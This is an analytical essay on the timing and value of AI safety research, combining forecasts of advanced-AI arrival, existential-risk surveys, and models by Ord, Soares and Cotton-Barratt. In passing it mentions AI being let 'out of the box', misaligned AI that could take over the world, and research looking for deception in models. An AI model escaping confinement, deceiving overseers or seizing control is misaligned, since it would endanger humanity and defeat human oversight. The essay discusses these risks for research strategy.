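# When AI safety research is worth most, and how much it can achieve

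## The question and the quantities it depends on

AI safety research aims to make advanced AI systems behave as people intend and to keep them from causing large-scale harm, up to human extinction. Trained people and money for this work are scarce, and a year of work or a million dollars may achieve far more at one date than at another. *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a topic page on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, makes a similar point about existential risks in general. It says that the best way to reduce a risk depends on the time-frame considered, so a community that faces several possible dates for a risk needs a portfolio of efforts aimed at each.

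Suppose a researcher in December 2026 has a year's salary in hand. She can study the failures of a current AI model, spend the year training two newcomers, or save the money for safety work in 2030. If AI able to transform the world arrives in 2029, the work she saved for will come too late and the newcomers will have barely started. If it arrives in 2040, the model she studied will be long obsolete, but the newcomers may have a decade of work behind them. Her choice also depends on how likely AI is to go wrong, because her work can avert a catastrophe only if one would otherwise have happened. It depends on what other people work on too, because her help is unnecessary on a problem that two hundred others will solve by 2030.

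### The basic formula

All of this fits into one sum over the possible arrival dates *t*:

value of the work = Σ p(t) × Δ(t) × V(t)

Here p(t) is the probability that AI arrives at date t, Δ(t) is how much the work changes the chance of success if AI arrives then, and V(t) is the value of success at that date. Success means that humanity gets through the arrival of advanced AI without an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of its power over its own future.

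Several of the field's terms refer to this sum or parts of it. A person's *timelines* are her whole probability distribution p(t) over the date when AI becomes able to transform the world or to automate AI research. The *leverage* of a piece of work on a given timeline is its expected impact if that timeline is the true one, Δ(t) × V(t), before multiplying by the probability. *Marginal value* is the full sum for one more unit of work or money, given all the work that others will do anyway. Δ therefore compares the world with her contribution to the same world without it, rather than to a world with no safety research.

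The table shows the calculation for the researcher's three options with two possible dates. All its numbers are invented. Gains are given as added chances of success in a million, and success has the same value at both dates.

| Option | Gain if AI arrives in 2029 | Gain if AI arrives in 2040 | Expected gain, 10% on 2029 | Expected gain, 25% on 2029 | Expected gain, 50% on 2029 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
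| Study a current model | 20 | 4 | 5.6 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Train two newcomers | 8 | 10 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Save until 2030 | 0 | 12 | 10.8 | 9.0 | 6.0 |

With these numbers, saving is the best option if she gives 2029 less than a 20% chance, studying the model if she gives it more than a third, and training newcomers in between. A fairly small change in her probabilities can therefore change which option is best. High leverage on one date isn't enough to decide the choice. Studying the model does five times as much good in 2029 as in 2040, but if she gives 2029 a 10% chance, most of its expected gain (3.6 out of 5.6) still comes from 2040. In each of the three columns, training newcomers is at most a quarter below the best option, so it might suit someone who distrusts her own probabilities.

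In practice, the hard part is estimating Δ, and two ideas help. *Tractability* is how much of a problem a given proportional increase in effort is expected to solve. *Neglectedness* is how little effort the problem receives. They work together because one person adds proportionally more to a small field. A new researcher adds 0.5% to the effort in a field of 200, but only 0.05% in a field of 2,000. If the two problems are equally large and equally tractable, she does ten times as much good in the smaller field.

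Suppose 1,000 researchers together lower the risk by 10 percentage points, an average of 0.01 points each, and the first 500 alone would have lowered it by 7. Then the other 500 added an average of only 0.006 points each, and the next person to join will probably add less than that.

### When advanced AI might arrive

Published forecasts of p(t) lie decades apart, partly because the forecasters disagree and partly because they are forecasting different events.

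Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*. Its members forecast when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone comes before AI that matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, which the group forecasts separately. The forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible and that no government steps in to slow it, a condition the group made explicit in its August 2026 update. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in the August update the group's dates moved only slightly earlier. Brendan Halstead, a newer contributor, gives the Automated Coder a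 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. The group's model gave him 70% and nearly 90%, which he thought too confident.

One of the group's methods, simple enough to redo by hand, starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028. But the present uplift is poorly known. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, based on a study by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, while a survey of Anthropic's staff gave 4. If the present uplift is 1.04 and the other guesses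 stay the same, the growth takes 8.9 doublings and the date moves to the spring of 2030.

The group extrapolates to the Automated Coder in two other ways, from company revenue and from the length of task that AI can complete, and all three methods give similar dates. It also compares its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, with what has happened since. That scenario put the milestone at the start of 2027. If events continue at 75% of the scenario's pace, the milestone will arrive in mid-2027, or in early 2028 at 60%. Kokotajlo takes the agreement as some reason for confidence. It is probably weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people guessed the parameters each time and concede that they may have unknowingly favoured their existing views.

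On Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, about 1,900 forecasters predict when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. In late October 2026 their forecast was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. The forecast for a "weakly general" system was September 2027, with a range from September 2026 to November 2029. Both forecasts are for the announcement of a system, which need not be on sale at a price an employer would pay.

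The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate prediction) in April and May 2026. It defined artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80% by 25% gives a rough unconditional chance of 20% by 2039.

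This panel may underestimate how fast AI is progressing. It also forecast the longest software task that an AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and the experts' median was 3.4 hours of human working time. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model while the survey was still open, with more than seven months of the year left.

These forecasts support opposite choices in the invented table. Halstead's 60% by January 2030 favours studying the current model. The institute's experts give about 20% by 2039, so their probability for 2029 must be much lower, which favours saving. Some of the conflict comes from the definitions, since an Automated Coder could arrive in 2029, many years before AGI in the institute's sense. A safety researcher may well care more about the earlier event, because it is relevant to how soon AI systems can take over AI research.

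Even the same respondents can give dates that are generations apart. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading machine-learning venues since 2016. It carried out its fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, as reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) from Portfolio, a Hungarian news site. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 round and 2047 in the 2023 round. But when asked when it will be possible to automate every occupation, they gave 2098. It is hard to see what could happen in the 56 years between, and AI Impacts has no clear explanation for the gap. The 2023 round had a similar gap of more than 69 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of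 forecasting methods.

Some researchers think the event has already happened. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. In it, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, defined as AI that performs at the level of a well-trained human across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Another 24.3% expected it within two years. Anyone using the formula therefore has to choose the event before estimating its date. The relevant event is the one after which their particular work can no longer make a difference.

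### How likely it is to go wrong

A *risk estimate* is someone's probability that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe. It sets an upper limit on Δ. If the risk is 1%, safety work can raise the chance of success by at most one percentage point, whereas a 50% risk leaves room for a gain of up to fifty points, though each point may be harder to gain.

The most quoted figure comes from the AI Impacts surveys, which ask for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In the newest round, Portfolio reports, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. The doubling of the median probably overstates the change, since the mean rose by only two points. People answer such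 questions in round numbers, and across three pooled versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, so the median only just reached that figure. The spread between individuals matters more for the formula, and 26% of the pooled respondents put the risk at 25% or higher.

These answers have known weaknesses. One in ten of the people invited replied, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, and the data were almost two years old by late 2026. The Cybernews poll is more recent, but it is small and defines catastrophe less precisely. More than four in ten of its respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. That share is fairly close to the AI Impacts result.

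Other groups' estimates are much further away. On Metaculus, 168 forecasters put the chance that humans are extinct five years after AGI at 1%. This may understate the risk, because the question excludes disempowerment and later extinction, and because nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction. People who came to a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% before it began, on a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the difference to who chose to attend.

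Individual specialists' estimates cover the same range. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls extinction the most likely outcome, while Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Her objection is a good reason to distrust any precise figure. The researcher still has to judge the risk, though, because whichever of the three options she picks, she is acting as if it were large or small.

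*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an experiment in which 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The 10% figure matches the human median, but it hardly counts as independent evidence because the models learned from human writing, probably including reports of these surveys.

*AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (IDM, 2026) summarises a study by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative that gives much higher estimates. Its 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. These are not estimates of extinction risk, because a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe. Unlike most surveys, the study also addresses tractability. When the experts assumed cost-effective countermeasures, their estimates fell for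 every risk, but five risks stayed above 10%.

The formula also has to account for the link between risk and arrival date. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) surveyed experts in May and June. The median expert put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid. Suppose the researcher adopts these estimates, thinks slow and rapid progress equally likely, and has a project that would remove a hundredth of the risk, but only if progress is rapid. The project would then cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points if progress is rapid, so its expected value is half that, or 0.05 points. If she instead used her average risk of 6%, she would get 0.03 points and undervalue the project by two fifths.

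## What makes the same work worth more early or late

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) described five effects that make an hour of work worth more at one date than at another. Nearsightedness is a reason to wait, while the other four (course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth) are reasons to start early. He concluded that over the following decade people worried about existential risk should put more effort into choosing priorities, building skills and recruiting, and leave more of the research on specific risks to later decades.

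Ord assumed there was plenty of time. In a survey of 174 experts by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the median respondent thought roughly human-level AI would be 50% likely by 2040. The field's "Top 100" researchers who responded gave 2050. Ord inferred that most of the risk from AI lay some 25 to 35 years away.

### Nearsightedness

The further away a problem is, the harder it is to predict what form it will take. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She may then find that AI was not the main risk, that she worked on the wrong part of it, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Later researchers may also have tools that make the same work easier. For these reasons, Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research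 done later.

A few moderate doubts are enough to reduce the value of early work to a tenth of what it would be later. Suppose a researcher in 2014 gives herself a 50% chance each of having picked the right risk, having picked the right approach to it, and doing work that nobody else would have done. Suppose also that later tools will halve the labour. Her work then has 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%, of its later value. If each of the four factors is 0.8 instead, it has 41%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how quickly the loss shrinks as the problem becomes clearer.

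The likely form of human-level AI has become much clearer since 2014. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a summary of interviews with people in the field, many respondents expected the first human-level AI to belong to the same paradigm as language models such as GPT-4, probably larger and with some new tweaks. A smaller number thought it would take bigger breakthroughs. If the larger group is right, a researcher in 2026 can study systems closely related to the one she worries about, which nobody could do in 2014. Uncertainty about future research tools hasn't shrunk in the same way, because AI systems may soon do much of the research themselves.

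### Course setting and self-improvement

Course setting means finding out which direction a collective effort should take and turning it that way. Ord's example is a movement that trains specialists in one risk when it would do better with generalists. Such a mistake wastes more work the longer people act on it, and the waste grows faster in a growing field. Suppose 50 researchers are following an approach to alignment that can't work, and their number grows by 20% a year. Someone who exposes the flaw after five years rather than ten saves the field about 930 person-years of work.

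For example, in the years after OpenAI's founding, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that people might build AGI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence, and that researchers could usefully work on aligning such systems. Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history of the field by a former OpenAI researcher, judges that events have borne out the prediction about AGI. Anyone who accepted it early gained years of work on relevant systems. But if Christiano had been wrong, his advice would have misdirected people, so nearsightedness affects course setting too.

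Self-improvement covers lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep, such as a degree, better time management or political influence. Organisations can improve themselves too, and Ord thought it particularly important for them to lower their own risk of collapse. Suppose a safety researcher spends a year learning to train large models and is 20% more productive afterwards. She makes up the lost year after five more years of work. If she has 25 years left after the training, she gains the equivalent of four years of work, but if she has only three, she loses almost five months.

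Another advantage of money, influence and general skills is that people can decide later how to use them. If the most urgent problem in 2035 is one that nobody foresaw, a fund can still pay for work on it. Ord therefore expected the best career advice to change over the decades, from movement building and course setting to accumulating flexible resources, and then to specialist technical work.

### Growth

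Some work is worth more early because the money or recruits it produces bring in more over time. Savings in the stock market might earn a few per cent a year after inflation, enough to buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. A movement can grow faster because recruits recruit others. Ord thought double-digit percentage growth was possible until the movement had reached most of the people with a natural interest in it. He wrote that an early hour of movement building could very well produce a hundred extra hours of labour later.

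When he compared values rather than hours, however, he suggested that early work on growth or course setting might be worth ten times as much as other uses of the time. He doesn't explain why this figure is lower, but one likely reason is that a hundred hours of work in a large, mature field achieve less per hour than the first hours in a small one.

The table shows how much labour one extra hour becomes if it joins a steadily growing movement today. The last column uses the logistic curve, a standard model in which growth slows as the movement runs out of people to reach. The ceiling is 100 times the movement's present size. The extra labour is then 10,000*g* / (*g* + 99)², where *g* is 1.2 to the power of the number of years.

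| Years until the labour is needed | Growth of 3% a year | Growth of 20% a year | 20% a year at first, with a ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 1.4 | 8.9 | 7.7 |
| 25 | 2.1 | 95 | 25 |
| 35 | 2.8 | 591 | 12 |

If a movement grows 20% a year, one hour of work becomes 95 hours in 25 years, which is consistent with Ord's figure of a hundred over the horizon he assumed. In three years, it becomes only 1.7 hours. The movement would have to grow 4.6-fold every year to turn one hour into a hundred in that time.

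The ceiling makes a large difference over long periods. Under the logistic curve, an extra hour is worth most after about 25 years, when the movement has reached half its final size, and less after that, because the hour only brings forward growth that would have happened anyway. Once the movement is near its final size, it hardly matters who joined first. Ord similarly suggested that an organisation which grows quickly and then plateaus is better understood as self-improvement. He also warned that rapid growth could change a movement's core values or make it more likely to collapse.

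Ord now expects less time than he did in 2014. His *Broad Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, by which he loosely means AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. At 20% annual growth, an hour becomes about nine hours in the twelve years to 2038, a tenth of what it becomes in 25 years. For someone who accepts Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028 for the Automated Coder, which is at most two years away, an hour becomes no more than about 1.4 hours.

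Nearsightedness also reduces the value of direct research less when the deadline is close. If the loss builds up at a steady rate to a factor of ten over 25 years, it is only a factor of 1.3 over three years, so an hour of research now is worth about 0.76 of an hour in three years' time. An hour of recruiting is worth 1.7 of those later hours, before subtracting the time that recruits need to learn the work. The choice between recruiting and research is therefore close, whereas the case for recruiting was overwhelming when the deadline was distant.

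A researcher who is unsure of the date has to average over the possibilities, and late dates contribute heavily to that average. Suppose she gives a 20% chance to three years, 60% to twelve and 20% to twenty-five. If the movement grows 20% a year without limit, an hour of recruiting becomes about 25 hours on average, and more than three quarters of that comes from the 25-year case. With the ceiling, the average falls to 10 hours, half of them from the 25-year case. Her decision to recruit would depend heavily on a date she thinks unlikely, and on whether the movement could keep growing until then.

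### Serial depth

Serial depth is the number of research steps that people have to take one after another. For example, a safety team can't design an experiment around a result it doesn't have yet, however many people it has. If safe AI is many such steps away, someone has to start early, because extra staff near the end can't make up for the lost years.

Ord was less certain of this effect than of the other four. He thought it obvious that nobody should save all research labour for the last possible year, but he didn't know how many years of head start the chain would need. The examples he knew from the business literature took a couple of years at most. In 2014, with at least 25 years apparently left, a two-year chain was no reason to hurry. It is a much better reason now, because a two-year chain must start in 2026 to finish by Kokotajlo's date.

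Nate Soares thinks the chain is far longer. He wrote *A note about differential technological development* (2022) in reply to researchers who defended work that makes AI more capable by arguing that it helped alignment even more. He asks the reader to suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 form four 25-year lines of thought that no amount of help can shorten.

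In this model, 40 people who start 25 years before AGI can finish everything, with 36 working through the five-year pieces and four following the long lines, but 10,000 people who start 20 years before AGI will fail because the long lines can't be finished in time. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal, even if doing so provides all 900 person-years of the divisible research. In the basic formula, Δ is zero for anyone who adds to the divisible part when the long lines will be late.

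Soares considers the search for a theory of minds, and for the right concepts to think about them, the most serial work. He compares it to Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, each of which, in his view, required someone to withdraw for a handful of years and rebuild the basic ideas. Whole fields can also grow up around slightly wrong concepts. It may then take a new generation, trained in those concepts but young enough to abandon them, to find better ones. Observing how current AI systems behave is much easier to divide among people, because many can make observations at the same time.

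The history Soares cites supports his figure of 25 years only loosely. Each round of rethinking took a handful of years, so 25 years would require several in succession, and he gives no evidence of how many alignment will take. A 25-year line of thought that began in 2022 would end in 2047, long after the dates that Kokotajlo and the Metaculus forecasters expect. If they are right, starting more theoretical work now won't help unless AI also slows down. The argument therefore supports delaying AI more than it supports early theory, and delay was Soares's main concern.

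In the discussion under Soares's note, one reader objected that all his examples come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial. The reader argued that engineering is much easier to do in parallel, as the speed of technological progress in wartime suggests. Another replied that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what solving it would involve even in principle, but that many engineers could work on it once there is a framework. One commenter also suggested that rough practical methods, without a complete theory, might be enough to align AI of about human level, which could then help to align its successors.

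Most current empirical work seems to be parallel, meaning that teams can work at the same time without waiting for each other. One team can look for deception in a model while another tests how easily users can manipulate it. Some of this work also has serial parts, which have to be done in order. For example, people who study the internals of neural networks had to work out how to interpret the current type of network before others could build on their methods. Parallel work can also show which long theoretical projects are worth starting, so it isn't always a distraction from them.

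Evidence from recent models partly supports the craft view. According to Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), models have become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications. This happened without the kind of theory Soares wants. But the same essay says the improvement is too slow for the rising stakes and that robustness against deliberate attacks remains unsolved. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) estimates that the work is perhaps 10% to 20% complete and expresses doubt that it will be finished in time. Both essays' assessments are personal judgements, and neither establishes whether the remaining work is serial.

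Better tools can also shorten a chain. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers engineers who want to make a robot factory more productive. They have to find improvements, build them and test them, probably several times over, and extra staff can't remove the waiting. But with an accurate simulator of the production line, they could run many of the tests at once. Epoch AI calls such tools "parallelization technology" and gives software that coordinates teams of AI agents as an example. A safety researcher who builds a good testing environment might similarly save others years of sequential work. A simulator for the kind of conceptual work Soares has in mind is much harder to imagine.

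### Ord's exceptions and the decade after 2014

Ord argued that some early research is still valuable because of its effects on course setting, self-improvement and growth. People might need some of it to learn whether a risk is credible or which part of the risk to work on. Some might give the subject enough academic credibility to attract mainstream researchers, who could then do far more than its founders. Early results can also help with fundraising and recruitment, since it is hard to keep a movement going if its subject stays abstract for years.

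A reader commenting on Ord's paper in 2014 made the related point that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while talking about research attracts people who like to talk. Replying to the question *What are the best examples of progress in AI Safety research*, Christiano similarly said that nobody will deploy today's safety algorithms directly, and that they are mainly useful for speeding up the development of later ones and giving researchers practice. These exceptions are so broad that almost any early project could fall under one of them. To use Ord's advice, a funder would have to ask how many people a project is likely to attract, or which decision its result could change.

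In January 2026 Toby Tremlett, who selects posts to feature on the EA Forum, recirculated the paper and polled readers on whether, over the decade, the movement should have put more into growing its community and less into research. One commenter, Mjreard, thought the movement was still short of the talent and power that big problems demand, and that it had several times drained resources from projects that were good at producing growth. Ulf Graf suggested that it could have invested in growth like the School for Moral Ambition, which encourages people into socially useful careers. Clara Torres Latorre said her answer rested largely on her view that people who expect AI soon have more influence on the debate than their forecasts deserve. These three commenters chose to reply, and none of them tried to estimate what the alternative would have achieved.

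Ord's own examples from the period are more concrete. In 2009 he and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. By 2026 more than 10,000 people had joined, and he credits the organisation with thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. When he first met Allan Dafoe, ten years before he wrote *Broad Timelines*, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now has hundreds of practitioners. He also almost didn't write his book *The Precipice* because he feared that AGI was too close, and he now counts it among the best things he has done. These examples show that slow projects can succeed, but he picked them because they did, so they are weak evidence of how often such projects fail. He has also argued that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected today than they will be later, which is a reason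 to do direct work now.

The clearest case of early direct work that lasted is learning from human preferences. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI agents on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. A second model learned to predict those judgements, and the agents learned to behave in ways it scored highly. The first agents learned simple behaviours in toy environments. Ngo recounts that researchers then applied the method to language models, and it became part of ChatGPT. Ord's estimate of a tenth implies that most research from that time would be of little use by now. This method has remained useful, probably because it was developed with neural networks, which went on to succeed.

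It is less clear whether the work made the world safer. Ngo argues that the later engineering was much like what someone would have done purely to make AI more capable, and that ChatGPT drew many billions of dollars into the field. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good dialogues instead of using human feedback. Ngo objects that OpenAI's raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to a 175-billion-parameter model that, as he reads it, had learned only from examples. If Ngo is right, the work moved p(t) itself towards earlier dates. Its benefits then have to be weighed against the loss of time for all other safety research, which Soares had warned about.

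Other early work has found less use so far. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares's organisation, spent much of the 2010s on "agent foundations", the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and decide. Little of it has proved relevant to training large neural networks, and *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* argues that certain earlier concerns about AI don't apply to language models at all. Some theoretical predictions did better. In *What predictions from theoretical AI Safety research have been confirmed*, freedomandutility (2024) asked EA Forum users for examples. One user cited the prediction that people would choose to let AI "out of the box" rather than keep it confined. Another cited the prediction that AI systems trained as general problem-solvers would become aware of their own circumstances without any special insight from their designers.

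The comparison also depends on how many other people work on each area. Andrew Critch's *Some AI Research Areas and Their Relevance to Existential Safety* (2020) scored research areas out of ten, though he called the scores entirely subjective. He gave agent foundations 3 for helpfulness, and 9 for neglect in 2015, falling to 7 by 2030. Research on making AI reliable in unfamiliar conditions got only 1 for helpfulness, and its neglect score fell from 5 to 1 over the same period. On these scores, a researcher who entered the more practical area in 2015 was mostly doing work that others would soon have taken up. Ngo has returned to agent foundations, and now wants to use a better understanding of intelligence to align neural networks that companies will build without that understanding.

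## Uncertain deadlines and diminishing returns

Ord's advice assumed that the deadline was decades away. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt, also at the Future of Humanity Institute, asked how people should divide their work when they don't know the deadline. He concluded that early deadlines deserve more work than their probability alone would suggest. If AI arrives early, less safety work will have been done, so each extra year of work will add more. The work for an early deadline also has to be done by people working today, because later researchers can only help prepare for a late one.

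### Deriving diminishing returns from ignorance

In an earlier essay, Cotton-Barratt shows why extra effort on a problem of unknown difficulty should have diminishing returns. He assumes that people solve the problem completely if total effort reaches a threshold, *D*, and achieve nothing if it falls short. For problems such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a precise description of human values, nobody can estimate *D* even to within a factor of ten. His rough test for this ignorance is that no range from X to 10X has more than a 30% chance of containing *D*.

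Suppose that making advanced AI safe takes somewhere between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, and that *D* is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range on a logarithmic scale. The range from 100 to 1,000 is then as likely as the range from 1,000 to 10,000. Each of the four factors of ten has a 25% chance, which passes Cotton-Barratt's test. If researchers put in a total of *x* years before AI arrives, their chance of success is

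P(x) = ln(x / 100) / ln(1,000,000 / 100) = ln(x / 100) / 9.21

Each doubling of *x* adds ln 2 / 9.21, or about 7.5 percentage points, wherever it starts. But going from 100 to 200 takes only 100 years of work, while going from 10,000 to 20,000 takes 10,000. The value of one more year is the slope of the curve:

P′(x) = 1 / (9.21x) ≈ 0.109 / x

With a total of 1,000 researcher-years, the chance of success is 25%, and one more researcher-year raises it by about 0.011 percentage points, or 1 in 9,200. With 10,000, the chance is 50%, and one more raises it by 1 in 92,000.

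Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving after 1,000 researcher-years of work and an 80% chance of arriving after 10,000. An extra researcher-year that is equally useful in both cases adds 0.0022 points through the early deadline and 0.0009 through the late one. The early deadline contributes two and a half times as much even though it is a quarter as likely.

This ratio doesn't change as researchers learn from failure. If they have worked for 500 years without success, and would have recognised it, they know that *D* is above 500. That narrows the range and makes one more year about 21% more valuable at both deadlines.

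Wider uncertainty makes any single contribution less valuable. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, which applies the same model to problems such as AI alignment, warns against planning around a single best guess. If a researcher were certain that *D* was 1,000 years and that others would do 999, her one year would decide whether the problem was solved. With the wide range above, her year has a 1 in 9,200 chance of being decisive. The essay recommends "moderate fatalism", which means accepting that one's own work probably won't be decisive and doing it anyway because the stakes are high enough.

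### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Cotton-Barratt compared two safety problems. In the "soon" problem, *S*, people first have to deal with roughly human-level AI within 20 years (by 2035). In the "later" problem, *L*, this happens in 20 to 70 years (2035 to 2085). He left out longer timelines because present work probably matters less for them.

For either problem *X*, the value of one more unit of work is

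v(X) = p(X) × m(X)

where p(X) is the probability of facing the problem and m(X) is the probability that one more unit of work solves it. Under logarithmic returns, m(X) is proportional to n(X) / r(X). Here r(X) is all the work that people will have done on the problem by the time they need a solution, and n(X) is how useful present work is compared with work done just before AI arrives, which allows for nearsightedness.

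His *fixed-work model* assumes that work done today has no effect on how much other people do. The comparison is then

v(S) / v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

His *growth model* assumes the opposite extreme, in which work attracts more work and the total grows exponentially until the deadline. If someone raises the total by 1% today, it stays 1% higher from then on, and under logarithmic returns this 1% is worth the same whenever AI arrives. At 20% annual growth, for example, one hour becomes 95 hours in 25 years, but the rest of the field's work also grows 95-fold. The length of the wait cancels out, and the comparison depends on the work done so far, h(X):

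v(S) / v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

To put numbers into the models, Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at his own institute.

| Ratio | What it compares | Estimates | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p(S)/p(L) | Probability of AI soon and later | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| n(S)/n(L) | Usefulness of present work on each problem | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| r(L)/r(S) | Total work by the deadline | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
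| h(L)/h(S) | Work done so far | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the fixed-work model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work on the soon problem is about three times as valuable as work on the later one. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later problem is about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth probably lay between them.

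The estimates are very few and all come from one institute. The eight probability estimates followed a group discussion, so they aren't independent. Combining the lowest estimates in every row gives 0.12 in the fixed-work model, and combining the highest gives 153. The corresponding range in the growth model is 0.17 to 17. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the conclusion. He mainly concluded that neither kind of work is better by several orders of magnitude, and only "weakly" that people should do more work on the soon problem.

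His full models include other terms that he thought would matter less. One accounts for the difficulty of one problem being more uncertain than that of the other. Even if one difficulty could span six orders of magnitude and the other only three, this would change the result by at most a factor of two. He also pointed out that the calculation should average 1/*r* rather than *r*. If the total work before an early deadline is equally likely to be 500 or 1,500 researcher-years, extra work is worth a third more than if the total were certain to be 1,000.

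### How likely an early deadline has to be

The same medians determine how probable "soon" must be for work on it to be the better choice. Soon must be at least 1/(1.5 × 10), or 1/15, as likely as later in the fixed-work model, and at least 1/3 as likely in the growth model. If AI is certain to arrive in one of the two periods, these ratios correspond to probabilities of about 6% and 25%. The institute's median of 0.22 lies between 1/15 and 1/3, so the models disagreed.

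The calculations below count the five years to the end of 2031 as "soon" and everything after that as later, because twenty years is now a long time to call "soon". In *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years. His view had not changed much by July 2026, when he argued in the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that it was likely a decade away. *Broad Timelines* also reproduces a forecast by Kokotajlo, who gave a 63% chance that AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of the next US presidential term in January 2033. His median was 2030, so at least half of his probability falls within the five years. The AI Futures Project has since moved its medians for this milestone earlier by about a year and a half.

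Some company leaders expect AGI even sooner. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia. His co-founder Demis Hassabis now expects it in 2028 or 2029, according to the Tom's Guide article *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Hassabis has acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, which is a reason to treat his dates with some caution.

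The Forecasting Research Institute's experts are the most sceptical group here. Their answers imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. If that probability is spread evenly over the 13 years from 2026, the chance of AGI within the next five years is about 8%.

| Forecast | Chance within five years | Soon relative to later | Fixed-work model | Growth model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
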